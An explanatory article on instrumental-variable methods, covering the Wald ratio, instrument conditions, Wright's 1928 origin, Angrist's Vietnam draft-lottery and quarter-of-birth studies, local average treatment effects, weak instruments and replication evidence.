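# Instrumental variables: removing the bias of confounders that cannot be observed, in statistics and in learned models

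## Hidden confounders and how an instrument gets around them

An instrumental variable helps researchers measure the effect of one thing on another when unmeasured factors, called hidden confounders, influence both. The variable, or instrument, is an outside influence that changes the supposed cause and has no other connection with the result. Researchers can estimate the effect without observing the confounders by using only the changes in the cause that the instrument produces. Economists began to develop the method in the 1920s. Epidemiologists and statisticians adopted it later, and machine-learning researchers now use it to train models as well as to estimate effects.

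Suppose a university offers free tutoring and wants to know whether it raises marks. Comparing students who went with students who stayed away can mislead, because students decide for themselves whether to go. If mostly keen students go, they would have earned better marks anyway, and the tutoring will look better than it is. If mostly struggling students go, the tutoring can look useless or even harmful while helping every one of them. Keenness affects both the treatment (the supposed cause, here tutoring) and the outcome (the result, here marks). A factor that does this is called a confounder, and it is hidden if nobody has measured it.

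Confounding of this sort is normal when people choose their own treatment. In *Instrumental Variables*, Imbens (2014) notes that Fisher and Neyman, who founded the statistics of experiments, worked with plots of land, where the experimenter assigns the fertiliser. Economists study people, families and firms, who choose their treatment based partly on the outcome they expect. Imbens illustrates this with a 1951 model by the economist Roy, in which everyone can either hunt or fish and each person does whichever brings in more. Comparing the average catches of fishers and hunters is then a poor guide to what would happen if a hunter took up fishing.

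### The bias in symbols

Write X for the treatment, Y for the outcome and U for the combined contribution of the hidden factors, and suppose that

Y = βX + U

where β is the effect, the amount by which Y rises when someone raises X by one unit and changes nothing else. Ordinary regression fits the straight line that leaves the smallest squared errors, and the slope of that line is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). (The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The variance, Var, measures how widely one quantity spreads.) Putting the equation for Y into the slope gives

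Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = β + Cov(X, U)/Var(X)

The last term is the bias, which is zero only if the treatment is uncorrelated with the hidden factors. If U has its own scale, so that Y = βX + γU, the bias becomes γ Cov(X, U)/Var(X). Cunningham derives this form in the textbook chapter *Instrumental variables*, using college and earnings as the example and ability as the hidden factor. Ability probably raises earnings, and able people probably go to college more often, so both γ and the covariance are positive and the regression overstates the effect of college on earnings. With struggling students at a tutoring centre, the covariance is negative and the regression understates the effect of tutoring.

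The bias does not shrink as the sample grows, so a million students give the same wrong answer as a thousand, only with a smaller standard error. Shalizi (2021), in the online notes *Instrumental Variables*, points out that the slope can differ from the true effect by any amount. The regression's residuals do not reveal the bias, because least squares always makes them uncorrelated with X, whatever the hidden factors are doing.

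Other methods can also remove the term. Randomisation requires the researcher to assign the treatment by chance, which makes X unrelated to U. Adjustment for measured confounders, or back-door adjustment, requires measuring enough of the common causes that the treatment is as good as random among people who match on them. Front-door adjustment requires a measured intermediate step that carries the whole effect of the treatment and that the hidden factors affect only through the treatment.

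Both kinds of adjustment need data that are often missing. Registrars don't record keenness, so nobody can compare tutored and untutored students who are equally keen. A front-door analysis would need a record of whatever the tutoring works through, such as exercises completed. It would be biased if tutoring also works through something unrecorded, such as confidence, or if keen students do more exercises with or without a tutor. Khamseh, in the lecture *Instrumental variable method*, lists the front-door criterion beside instruments as a method for unobserved confounders, which is fair, but it replaces one demand for data with another. Kang (2026), in *Causal Inference*, says that most observational studies, if not all, have unmeasured confounders. If so, adjustment alone will seldom remove all of the bias.

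### What an instrument has to be

Suppose the university assigns new students to dormitories at random, and some dormitories are next to the tutoring centre. Living near the centre is the instrument, Z. A causal diagram has four points joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. One arrow runs from Z to X, because students who live close by attend more often. Another runs from X to Y. Arrows also run from U, the hidden keenness, to both X and Y. Most importantly, no arrow joins Z and U, and none runs directly from Z to Y.

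An instrument has to meet three conditions, and each describes part of this picture.

- Relevance: the instrument changes the treatment. Students near the centre must really attend more.
- Independence: the instrument is unrelated to the hidden confounders. Random housing takes care of this, because keen students are as likely to land far away as near.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. Living near the centre must do nothing for a student's marks except by way of tutoring.

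Exclusion is easy to overlook. If the tutoring centre is inside the library, students who live nearby may also spend more evenings studying there, and their marks may rise for that reason. The housing lottery doesn't prevent this, because random assignment secures independence but doesn't limit how the instrument affects the outcome.

The diagram also shows why hidden keenness does not distort the association between address and marks. Two routes connect Z with Y. One follows the arrows from Z to X to Y. The other goes from Z to X, then backwards up the arrow to U, and on to Y. The second route carries no association because two arrows meet head to head at X, a meeting point that statisticians call a collider. A student's address and keenness both influence attendance, but that alone does not make address a clue to keenness. Any association between address and marks must therefore come through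 tutoring.

### Deriving the ratio

To see where each condition does its work, allow for the possibility that the instrument has a direct effect δ on the outcome:

Y = βX + δZ + U

Take the covariance of both sides with Z:

Cov(Z, Y) = β Cov(Z, X) + δ Var(Z) + Cov(Z, U)

Exclusion makes δ zero and removes the middle term. Independence makes Cov(Z, U) zero and removes the last one. What remains is Cov(Z, Y) = β Cov(Z, X), and relevance, which means that Cov(Z, X) is not zero, allows the division:

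β = Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, X)

This is the Wald ratio, named after the statistician Abraham Wald. It uses only measured variables, because U has dropped out. Dividing the top and bottom by Var(Z) turns each into the slope of an ordinary regression. The top is the slope of outcome on instrument, called the reduced form, and the bottom is the slope of treatment on instrument, called the first stage. When Z takes only two values, both are differences between group averages. If students near the centre attend four more sessions a term than the rest and score two marks higher, the ratio gives an effect of half a mark per session.

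Many textbooks merge independence and exclusion into one condition. Stock (2011), in *Philip Green Wright, the Identification Problem in Econometrics, and Its Solution*, derives the formula from relevance and what he calls exogeneity, meaning that the instrument is uncorrelated with everything in the outcome equation besides the treatment. The algebra is the same, but keeping independence and exclusion apart is useful because they need different evidence. A researcher defends independence with facts about how the instrument's values were determined, and exclusion with facts about how the instrument affects the outcome.

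Without the two conditions the ratio equals

β + [δ Var(Z) + Cov(Z, U)]/Cov(Z, X)

so that the first stage divides any breach of exclusion or independence. An instrument that barely moves the treatment turns a slight breach into a large error.

The derivation also assumes that β is the same for everyone. If the effect differs from person to person, then under some further assumptions the ratio gives the average effect among the compliers, the people whose treatment the instrument changes. With several instruments, two-stage least squares replaces the ratio. It predicts the treatment from all the instruments, then regresses the outcome on that prediction.

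### A case small enough to check by hand

Let U be −1 or 1 and Z be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. Let X = Z + U and Y = 2X + 3U, so the true effect of X on Y is 2.

| Z | U (hidden) | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Someone who sees only X and Y would run the ordinary regression. The average of X is 0.5 and the average of Y is 1. The products XY are 5, 0, 5 and 14, with an average of 6, so Cov(X, Y) = 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The squares of X are 1, 0, 1 and 4, with an average of 1.5, so Var(X) = 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. The slope is 5.5/1.25 = 4.4, more than double the true effect of 2. Since Cov(X, U) is 1 and γ is 3, the bias formula gives 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, which is the whole excess.

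Someone who also sees Z can recover the true effect. X averages 1 in the two rows with Z = 1 and 0 in the two rows with Z = 0, so the first stage is 1. The corresponding averages of Y are 2 and 0, so the reduced form is 2. The Wald ratio is therefore 2/1 = 2. The ratio of covariances, Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, X) = 0.5/0.25, gives the same answer. The method works because each value of Z comes with one row of U = −1 and one of U = 1, so U cancels out of every average.

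The wrong slope, 4.4, predicts Y better than the true slope, 2. Y has a variance of 26, and the line with slope 4.4 leaves a mean squared error of 1.8, while the best line with slope 2 leaves 9. A forecaster predicting Y for new rows from the same source should use 4.4, since a high X is a sign of a high U, and U strongly affects Y. Someone who intends to change X by hand should use 2, because that change does not affect U.

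Using the instrument as a control, by regressing Y on X and Z together, gives a worse estimate here than leaving Z out. The equation Y = 5X − 3Z fits all four rows exactly, and its coefficient on X is 5, further from the truth than 4.4. Controlling for Z removes the part of the variation in X that is unrelated to the hidden factor and keeps the part that is related to it. Judea Pearl has written about such bias-amplifying variables. An instrument removes the bias only when it is used in the ratio, or in a method built on the same idea.

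### Which conditions data can check

Relevance is the only condition that can be checked from the data, because Z and X are both observed. A regression of X on Z shows whether the instrument changes the treatment and by how much.

The evidence for independence can only be partial. A researcher can compare the students near the centre with the others on age, past marks and other recorded traits, and a large difference would count against independence. But U is hidden, so similarity on the recorded traits proves little about it. Suppose that, in the same four rows, the combinations (Z = 0, U = −1) and (Z = 1, U = 1) are three times as common as the other two. The instrument is now related to the hidden factor, the first stage rises from 1 to 2, the reduced form rises to 7, and the ratio is 3.5. To an analyst who cannot observe U, the instrument would look twice as strong as before.

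Exclusion is even harder to check. Suppose that the treatment in the four rows has no effect and that the outcome follows Y = 2Z + 5U, with X = Z + U as before. The outcomes are still −5, −3, 5 and 7, as in the table. The Wald ratio is still 2, though the true effect is now zero and the instrument acts on the outcome directly. This case and the original one produce the same values of Z, X and Y, so no sample, however large, can distinguish them. Pearl derived an inequality for discrete treatments that some invalid instruments violate, so data can occasionally show that an instrument is invalid. Satisfying the inequality does not establish that an instrument is valid.

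So the case for exclusion rests on knowledge of the subject, and researchers have to argue it. Cunningham's rule of thumb, the strangeness principle, is that a correlation between a good instrument and the outcome should baffle an intelligent layperson until somebody names the treatment. His main example is a 1998 study by Angrist and Evans, in which American mothers whose first two children were of the same sex were almost a full percentage point less likely to have a paid job than mothers of a boy and a girl. The treatment is family size, because some parents want one of each, and those with two boys or two girls more often try for a third child. The sex of the children is close to random, which supports independence. Exclusion is more doubtful, because two sisters can share a bedroom and hand down clothes, and the savings might affect whether their mother needs to work. The strangeness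 principle doesn't help detect effects like this one, which bypass the treatment. It is more useful for ruling out hopeless candidates. In another of Cunningham's stories, a cook who worked on a Gordon Ramsay show credits a later success to the hard work that Ramsay inspired. Working on the show would be a poor instrument for hard work, and its correlation with success isn't strange, because a famous name can bring in investors and customers without any hard work.

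An instrument can also lose credibility as more people use it. If one study uses rainfall as an instrument for farm income and another uses it as an instrument for protest turnout, rainfall may affect each study's outcome through the other study's treatment. Shalizi points to a paper on this problem by Jonathan Mellon, whose title refers to 176 potential violations of exclusion in studies that use weather as an instrument.

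### Where the method came from

Philip G. Wright, an economist in Washington, published the method in 1928 in Appendix B of a book on the tariff on animal and vegetable oils. He needed to know how strongly supply and demand respond to price. Records of price and quantity could not show this, because each recorded pair is a point where a supply curve and a demand curve cross, and both curves keep moving. Henry Moore had met this problem in 1914, when he found that the quantity of pig iron rose with its price and announced a new type of demand curve. Wright replied in a 1915 review that Moore might have traced the supply curve as demand shifted. In the appendix, Wright solved the problem by using an outside factor that shifts one curve and leaves the other alone. Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?*, infer that for butter and flaxseed he used the price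 of a substitute to shift demand and the yield per acre to shift supply. He multiplied the supply equation by the outside factor, summed over the observations and dropped the term unrelated to that factor, which is the derivation given above. Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2025), in *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables*, restate his result in modern notation as a ratio of two averages. The denominator must not be zero, which is the relevance condition.

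The authorship of Appendix B was long in doubt. The appendix is far more sophisticated than the 285 pages before it, and the second of its two derivations uses path analysis, a technique with causal diagrams that Philip Wright's son Sewall, a geneticist, had invented. Several historians therefore credited Sewall. Stock and Trebbi compared the appendix with 45 blocks of text known to be by one or the other, counting common words and grammatical constructions. All six blocks from the appendix were grouped with Philip's writing. Stock and Trebbi were less sure whose idea the method was, though they leaned towards Philip. Stock and Kerry Clark later obtained letters from the winter of 1925–26 in which Philip and Sewall work out the solutions together. Philip had also sent a paper on the method to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which rejected it. Econometricians overlooked the appendix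 too, and the profession reinvented the method about two decades later.

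## Military service and earnings: the draft lottery as an instrument

From 1970 the United States used a lottery to decide which men it could draft for the Vietnam War. In *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery* (1990), the economist Joshua Angrist used this lottery to estimate the effect of military service on men's later civilian earnings. His instrument was a lottery number low enough to expose a man to the draft. Angrist estimated that white veterans in the early 1980s earned about 15 percent less than comparable men who had not served.

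Comparing veterans with other men could not have established this. Men with poor civilian prospects were probably more likely to enlist, which would make veterans look worse off even if service did them no harm. The armed forces also screened out men with poor health or low test scores, which would make veterans look better off. In 1970 half of all registrants failed the pre-induction examination, and inspectors rejected a fifth of the rest at induction. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and earlier studies had disagreed about whether veterans earned more or less than others.

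### How the lottery worked

In a televised draw, officials gave each date of birth a random number. The Defense Department called men in order of their numbers, up to a ceiling it announced later in the year, once it knew how many men it needed. The ceiling was 195 in 1970, 125 in 1971 and 95 in 1972. Men with numbers up to the ceiling were draft-eligible, and the rest could no longer be drafted. The 1970 lottery covered men born from 1944 to 1950, and each later one covered a single year of birth. Men born in 1953 received numbers, but the government drafted nobody after 1972. Angrist left out men born before 1950 because most of those who served had joined before the first draw.

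Draft eligibility made military service more likely but did not determine it. Some eligible men got deferments or failed the examination, and many men with high lottery numbers volunteered.

Eligible and ineligible men earned about the same before the draft, which supports the independence condition. Among white men born in 1950, those who turned out to be eligible earned $2 less than the others in 1969, with a standard error of about $35. The gap grew to $234 in 1970, when the lottery draft first applied to these men, and to $326 in 1971.

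In the first draw, officials drew the dates by hand, and the lottery numbers ended up correlated with month of birth. Angrist and Chen (2011), in *Schooling and the Vietnam-Era GI Bill*, therefore adjusted for month of birth and found that it made little practical difference. A study of American election surveys, summarised on the website PoliSciData, found that people born in the last quarter of the year, whom this flaw affected most, were largely indistinguishable from everyone else.

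### The Wald ratio for men born in 1950

The Social Security records that Angrist used contained earnings but did not reliably show who had served, so he took the service rates from a Census Bureau survey. This works because the numerator and denominator of the Wald ratio can come from separate samples.

For white men born in 1950 the calculation runs as follows.

- First stage: 35.3 percent of eligible men served and 19.3 percent of ineligible men did, a difference of 0.159.
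- Reduced form: in 1981 eligible men earned $487.80 less on average than ineligible men, after a correction for Social Security's cap on recorded earnings.
- Wald ratio: −487.80/0.159 is about −$3,070 a year, or −$2,196 in 1978 dollars.

The division is needed because the $488 is an average over all eligible men, most of whom never served. If service accounts for the whole difference, the loss fell on about 16 men in every hundred, who must have lost much more than $488 on average.

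This estimate is imprecise. Angrist reported a standard error of $1,070, but his formula left out the uncertainty in the first stage. The correct formula, in errata he published six months later, raised the standard errors by roughly 10 percent, putting this estimate just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The case for a loss rests on the pattern across cohorts. Twelve such ratios, for three birth years and four years of earnings, are all negative, ranging from −$1,387 to −$3,324 in 1978 dollars. When Angrist pooled the data and used finer groups of lottery numbers, the estimate was −$1,920 with a standard error of $576.

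The method yielded little for nonwhite men. In the survey data for the 1950 cohort, the first-stage effect of draft eligibility on their service was 0.060 with a standard error of 0.085, too imprecise to establish that eligibility changed whether they served. Angrist has suggested elsewhere that more nonwhite men saw the military as an attractive career and would have joined whatever their lottery number.

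### How the loss faded

Angrist attributed the loss to missed civilian work experience. White veterans' earnings resembled those of men with two fewer years of civilian work, and he extrapolated that the gap would close at about age 50. Angrist, Chen and Song (2011), in *Long-term Consequences of Vietnam-Era Conscription*, followed white men born from 1950 to 1952 until 2007 and found that the gap closed by about age 40. Their data recorded service directly, so they could compare the lottery estimate with an ordinary regression. The figures below are differences in the logarithm of earnings, where −0.10 means roughly 10 percent less.

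| Years | Ordinary regression | Lottery estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | +0.015 | −0.153 (0.032) |
| 1980–1989 | −0.096 | −0.100 (0.039) |
| 1990–1999 | −0.083 | −0.023 (0.042) |
| 2000–2007 | −0.070 | −0.068 (0.048) |

The two methods give almost the same estimate for the 1980s. Ordinary regression misses a large loss in the 1970s and shows a loss in the 1990s that the lottery estimate does not confirm. The bias of ordinary regression therefore changed over the men's lives, and an analyst without the lottery could not have known in which decades the regression was accurate.

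The contrast is starker for schooling. In the 2000 census, white veterans had about half a year less schooling than other men of their age, after adjustment for date and state of birth. But Angrist and Chen used the lottery to estimate that service added about a third of a year. Men with less schooling were more likely to serve, and many of them then went to college with grants from the GI Bill, the government's education benefits for veterans.

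### Whom the estimate describes

The ratio would measure the effect of service on everyone if that effect were the same for everyone. It probably varied, because men with good jobs stood to lose more by leaving them to serve. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, worked out what the ratio measures when effects differ, and gave the draft lottery as their first example. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, extended the argument and applied it to the lottery's effect on mortality.

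The argument sorts men by what they would do with a low number and with a high one. That gives four types.

| Type | Serves if eligible? | Serves if ineligible? | Share of white men born in 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | yes | yes | 19.3% |
| Never-takers | no | no | 64.7% |
| Compliers | yes | no | 15.9% |
| Defiers | no | yes | assumed to be none |

Always-takers are volunteers who would have joined anyway. Never-takers include men with bad knees, men with deferments and men who would have gone to Canada. Compliers are men who served because of the lottery, either as draftees or as volunteers who enlisted because they expected to be drafted. If there are no defiers, the survey can be used to calculate the share of each group. Ineligible men who served must be always-takers, eligible men who did not serve must be never-takers, and the remaining share are compliers.

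The draw gave eligible and ineligible men the same mix of types, apart from chance. Always-takers served in both groups and never-takers in neither, so if exclusion holds, each type has the same average earnings in both groups and cancels out of the difference between them. Compliers served only if eligible, so the reduced form is the share of compliers multiplied by the average effect of service on them. The first stage is the share of compliers. Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives the average effect on compliers, which Imbens and Angrist named the local average treatment effect.

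Defiers would spoil this. A defier would enlist with a high number and refuse with a low one. Write c and d for the shares of compliers and defiers, and τ with a subscript for the average effect on each. The ratio is then

(c τ_c − d τ_d)/(c − d)

Suppose that 20 percent of men are compliers who each gain 1 from the treatment, and 10 percent are defiers who each gain 2. The numerator of the ratio is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the estimated effect is zero even though the treatment helps everybody. If the defiers gain 3, the ratio is −1. Imbens and Angrist therefore added a condition, monotonicity, which requires the instrument to push everyone it moves in the same direction. For the draft, this means that anyone who would serve with a given number would also serve with a lower one. That is believable, but no data can confirm it, because nobody observes what a man would have done with a different number.

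The assumption that there are no defiers is less believable in another of their examples. Two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and one admits more people than the other. Applicants may be assigned to an official by chance, and the assignment may affect them only through admission. But if the officials weigh several criteria differently, the stricter one will admit some people whom the more generous one would reject. Those people are defiers, and their presence means the ratio no longer has a clear meaning.

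### Whether compliers are the right people to study

Angrist and Chen calculated that compliers made up only about 23 percent of white veterans born from 1950 to 1952. Most of the others were true volunteers, about whom the lottery provides no evidence. Researchers cannot identify individual compliers, because an eligible man who served may have been a complier or an always-taker.

Angus Deaton objected in 2009 that researchers who work this way estimate whatever effect the instrument happens to identify, then claim it was the effect they had meant to study. James Heckman and Sergio Urzúa argued that the ratio has no fixed meaning, because a different instrument would have different compliers and so a different true answer. If the government had raised enlistment by doubling soldiers' pay, the men who joined as a result would have been unlike those the draft compelled, and the effect on their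 earnings might well have been different too. Heckman and Urzúa wanted researchers to state the policy question first and to model how people choose.

Imbens replied in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, whose title plays on the initials of the local average treatment effect. He granted that the average effect for compliers is seldom what researchers set out to learn. But he argued that when they cannot credibly estimate the average effect for everyone from the data, it is better to report the average for compliers alongside bounds on the overall average, and to keep any extrapolation separate so that readers can judge it.

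Imbens is persuasive about what to report, and his critics are right that the estimate is often applied more widely. The draft is a favourable case because the estimate covers the men who served because of the lottery, and they are the men who matter when asking what the country owes those it compelled to serve. But a 15 percent loss of earnings among reluctant conscripts is weak evidence for advising a teenager who is thinking of enlisting today, who would be a volunteer.

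### Could a low number affect earnings in other ways?

Like the random housing in the tutoring example, the lottery ensures independence but not exclusion. Angrist thought draft avoidance was perhaps the most serious threat to his estimate. Students could defer the draft, so some men with low numbers may have stayed in college to avoid service, and college raises earnings.

The first stage divides any direct effect, as the derivation of the ratio showed. With δ for the direct effect and π for the first stage,

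Wald ratio = β + δ/π

In the four-row example, a direct effect of 0.5 moves the estimate from 2 to 2.5. If the first stage were only 0.1, the same direct effect would move it to 2 + 0.5/0.1 = 7. In the draft lottery the first stage π was 0.159, and dividing by it multiplies any direct effect by about 6.3. If holding a low number reduced a man's earnings by $100 a year for some reason unrelated to service, the estimate would be off by about $630.

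Angrist argued that schooling would at least bias the estimate in a known direction. More schooling means higher earnings, so δ is positive and the true loss is larger than the estimate. Angrist and Chen's figures allow a rough estimate of the bias. Their third of a year of schooling is already a Wald ratio, so it does not need to be divided by π again. If, at worst, all of it came from men avoiding the draft, then at their estimated return of about 7 percent per year of schooling it would hide a loss of a little over 2 percent of earnings. An estimated loss of 15 percent would then mean a true loss of about 17 percent.

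Angrist and Chen doubted that draft avoidance explained even that much. President Nixon announced the end of college deferments in April 1970, and new ones stopped in 1971. Men born in 1952 could not get them, yet the lottery estimate of their extra schooling (0.32 years) is larger than for men born in 1950 (0.25 years). The GI Bill fits this pattern better than draft avoidance does. If the GI Bill explains the extra schooling, the exclusion restriction still holds, because that schooling resulted from service and is part of its effect.

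Heckman raised a different possibility in 1997, that employers may have preferred to train men with high numbers because the army was unlikely to draft them. That would make δ negative, and the estimate would exaggerate the loss. Men born in 1953 offer a partial test, since they held numbers but the government never drafted them. White men in that cohort with numbers up to 95 earned $34 more in 1981 than the others, so there is no sign that a low number itself reduced earnings. But the standard error is $199, so the test could easily miss a direct effect of $100, which would bias the estimate for the drafted cohorts by $630.

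Never-takers offer another way to check exclusion. They do not serve whatever their lottery number, so any effect the number has on them must be direct. If there are no defiers, eligible men who did not serve are all never-takers. Ineligible men who did not serve are a mixture of never-takers and compliers, roughly four to one in the 1950 cohort, so a researcher can only bound the direct effect. *The Effects of Vietnam-Era Military Service on the Long-Term Health of Veterans* (2021) applied such bounds to health and found no evidence against exclusion. That finding may not extend to earnings, and bounds can miss a modest violation.

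Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that in some common settings exclusion is likely to fail among always-takers and never-takers, because an instrument can change their circumstances without changing their treatment. For example, a volunteer with a low lottery number might have enlisted early to get better terms, and so had a different career in the forces.

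### Rain as an instrument

Few instruments come from a lottery, so researchers often use the weather, especially rainfall, which people cannot control and which affects much of what they do. These many effects make rainfall relevant as an instrument, but they also make exclusion hard to defend, because rain can affect the outcome in one study through the treatment examined in another.

Jonathan Mellon searched published research for every variable that anyone has linked to the weather. As the search widened, his count rose from 137 variables in the draft discussed in the blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020) to 194 in the published article, *Rain, rain, go away* (2025), which reviewed 289 studies. Each variable is a potential violation of the exclusion restriction, but most will be harmless for any particular outcome. For example, a link between rain and ice cream sales does not threaten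 a study of civil war. In his sensitivity analysis, however, Mellon found that many of the violations are large enough to overturn published results.

Many studies of conflict use rain as an instrument for income, on the theory that drought makes people poor and poverty leads to violence. The economist Heather Sarsons tested this use in Indian districts downstream of a dam, where irrigation makes income much less sensitive to rain and the first stage is therefore small. If rain affected riots only through income, it should have predicted riots poorly in those districts. Her working paper, as described on a Harvard IQSS blog, found that rain predicted riots as well there as elsewhere. A World Bank blog post pointed out that riots might spread to the irrigated districts from their rain-fed neighbours, and that she examined only the current year's rain, while some of the original studies also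 used the previous year's. These objections leave the question open, but a direct effect of rain would produce a result like hers, and a study that used rain alone would have attributed that effect to income.

### What replications have found

The formula β + δ/π implies that if exclusion or independence often fails a little, published estimates from weaker first stages should be further from the truth, and often much too large.

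Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science*, looked for this pattern. They collected the 114 articles published in three leading political science journals between 2010 and 2022 that relied on instruments for a single treatment. Only 71 had complete replication materials online. They reproduced at least one main result from 67 of these, which gave them 70 separate designs.

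In the article by Lal and colleagues, 68 of the 70 instrumental estimates were larger in size than the ordinary regression estimates, and 24 were at least five times larger. This is odd, since researchers usually turn to an instrument because they believe ordinary regression exaggerates the effect. Among instruments that were not randomised, the gap was larger when the first stage was weaker. This relationship almost disappeared among instruments from experiments.

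The pattern could also arise because compliers respond more strongly than other people, or because errors in measuring the treatment shrink ordinary estimates towards zero. Selective publication would produce it too, since a weak instrument gives a noisy estimate that reaches statistical significance only when it is large. Lal and colleagues think the main cause is weak instruments combined with failures of independence or exclusion. The contrast between experimental and other instruments supports this view because randomisation protects independence, although compliers and publication habits may also differ between the two kinds of study.

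Lal and colleagues also found the stated uncertainty unreliable. At least 11 percent of the designs used weak instruments. By the articles' own standard errors or p-values, 10 percent of the results were compatible with no effect. With more robust tests, the share rose to 17 to 35 percent, depending on the test. They cite similar findings from other fields, including a study of finance journals in which instrumental estimates also tended to be larger than ordinary ones.

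## Schooling and earnings: two-stage least squares and weak instruments

Angrist and Krueger (1991), in *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?*, used a man's quarter of birth as an instrument for his years of schooling to estimate the effect of schooling on earnings without bias from ability or family background. Their study became the standard example of two-stage least squares, and later of how weak instruments can mislead.

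### School laws and birthdays

Most American school districts admitted children to first grade only if they would turn six by 1 January of that school year, so boys born early in the year started school older. Among boys born in 1952, the average starting age was 6.45 for those born from January to March and 6.07 for those born from October to December. Most states let pupils leave on their sixteenth birthday, and some made them wait until seventeen or eighteen. If two boys born in the same year both leave on the day the law allows, the one born in January has had almost a year less of school than the one born in December.

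The law affects only pupils who want to leave early, so the difference in average schooling is small. Angrist and Krueger needed very large samples to measure it, which they took from the census. They concentrated on men in their forties, whose earnings hardly change with age. At thirty, men born in January would earn more than men born the following December simply because they are older.

| | Men born 1920–29 | Men born 1930–39 |
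|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 247,199 | 329,509 |
| Schooling, first-quarter births minus the rest | −0.126 years | −0.109 years |
| Weekly wage, first-quarter births minus the rest | −0.9% | −1.1% |
| Wald ratio (standard error) | 0.072 (0.022) | 0.102 (0.024) |
| Ordinary regression | 0.080 | 0.071 |

The estimates are again in logarithms, so 0.072 is a return of roughly 7 percent per year of schooling. Neither ratio differs significantly from the ordinary regression estimate.

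Angrist and Krueger had good evidence that the laws produce the difference in schooling. People born in the first quarter of the year in the 1930s were 1.9 percentage points less likely to finish high school than those born in the fourth quarter, while the proportion with a master's degree or doctorate showed no clear seasonal pattern. In the 1960 census, in states where pupils could leave at sixteen, enrolment was 4.5 points lower among those who had just turned sixteen than among those still fifteen. In states with a higher leaving age, the drop was only 0.6 points. Angrist and Krueger calculated that the laws kept about a third of potential dropouts in school in 1960 and about a tenth in 1980.

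The compliers are the pupils who would have left as soon as the law allowed. The ratio therefore estimates how some extra months of high school affected these pupils' earnings, and it gives no direct evidence about the effect of a college degree.

### Two-stage least squares step by step

The Wald ratio uses a single comparison, between men born in the first quarter and everyone else. The data allow many more comparisons, because the differences between the four quarters vary from one birth year to the next. Two-stage least squares combines them all into one estimate and adjusts for covariates (measured characteristics such as race and region). Angrist and Krueger applied it to men born in the 1930s as follows.

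1. They regressed years of schooling on the instruments and the covariates. The 30 instruments were indicators for the first, second and third quarter in each of the ten birth years, with the fourth quarter as the baseline. The covariates included an indicator for each birth year.
2. They used this regression to predict each man's schooling.
3. They regressed the logarithm of the weekly wage on predicted schooling and the same covariates. The slope on predicted schooling is the estimate.

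If birth year is the only covariate, a man's predicted schooling is the average for men born in the same quarter of the same year. The second regression fits a line to 40 pairs of averages, one pair per quarter, and compares quarters only within a birth year. Keen and reluctant pupils born in the same quarter have the same predicted schooling, so differences in keenness within a quarter no longer affect the slope.

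In matrix form, let y be the column of outcomes and let X have one column for the treatment and one for each covariate, including a column of ones. Let Z have one column for each instrument and the same covariate columns. The model is

y = Xβ + u

where β is now a list of coefficients, one of them the effect of the treatment. The first stage gives the predictions

X̂ = Z(Z′Z)⁻¹Z′X = PX

where P = Z(Z′Z)⁻¹Z′ is the matrix that turns any column into its least-squares prediction from Z. It reproduces the covariates exactly, because they are among the columns of Z, and replaces only the treatment. The second stage gives

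β̂ = (X̂′X̂)⁻¹X̂′y = (X′PX)⁻¹X′Py

With one instrument for one treatment, the formula simplifies to (Z′X)⁻¹Z′y. If the only covariate is the column of ones, the treatment's coefficient is the Wald ratio.

The same covariates have to appear in both regressions. The outcome can be written as X̂β + (X − X̂)β + u, so the second regression leaves the prediction error (X − X̂)β in its residual. Least squares makes that error uncorrelated with every first-stage regressor. If birth year is in the second regression but not the first, the error may be correlated with birth year, which would bias the estimate.

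### Why the printed standard errors are wrong

Running the two regressions separately gives the correct slope but the wrong standard error. The software treats predicted schooling as the real treatment, so it calculates the spread of y − X̂β̂. The formula needs the spread of y − Xβ̂, which uses actual schooling.

In the four-row example from the first section, X = Z + U and Y = 2X + 3U, so the predicted treatment is Z and the second regression finds the right slope of 2. Its residuals are 5U instead of the correct 3U, because they include the prediction error 2U. The printed standard error is therefore 5/3 of what it should be. If the hidden factor lowered the outcome, so that Y = 2X − 3U, the residuals would be −U and the printed standard error would be a third of the correct one. Dedicated routines avoid both errors by calculating the residuals from the actual treatment. If the errors have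 the same variance s² for everyone, the estimated variance of β̂ is s²(X′PX)⁻¹.

### Why there must be enough instruments

Two-stage least squares requires at least as many instruments as treatments. Suppose we want to estimate the effects of both schooling and military service on earnings, but have only one instrument. The first stage predicts each treatment as a multiple of that instrument, so the two predictions are perfectly collinear. The second regression then cannot separate their effects, and X̂′X̂ has no inverse. Covariates don't help, because they are already in the second regression.

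Two instruments are not enough either if both change schooling and service in the same proportion, because the predictions are still multiples of each other.

### The over-identification test

When there are more instruments than treatments, the researcher can check whether the estimates from different instruments agree. Angrist and Krueger regressed the two-stage residuals y − Xβ̂ on all the instruments and covariates, then multiplied the R² of that regression, the share of variance it explains, by the sample size. If all the instruments are valid and the effect is constant, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of instruments minus the number of treatments, which is 29 for 30 instruments and one treatment. A large value means that some instruments imply a different return to schooling from others.

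The instruments agreed for men born in the 1920s and 1930s, even in these huge samples, but the test rejected agreement for men born in the 1940s. A rejection may mean that at least one instrument is invalid, or that the instruments have different compliers, who gain different amounts from schooling.

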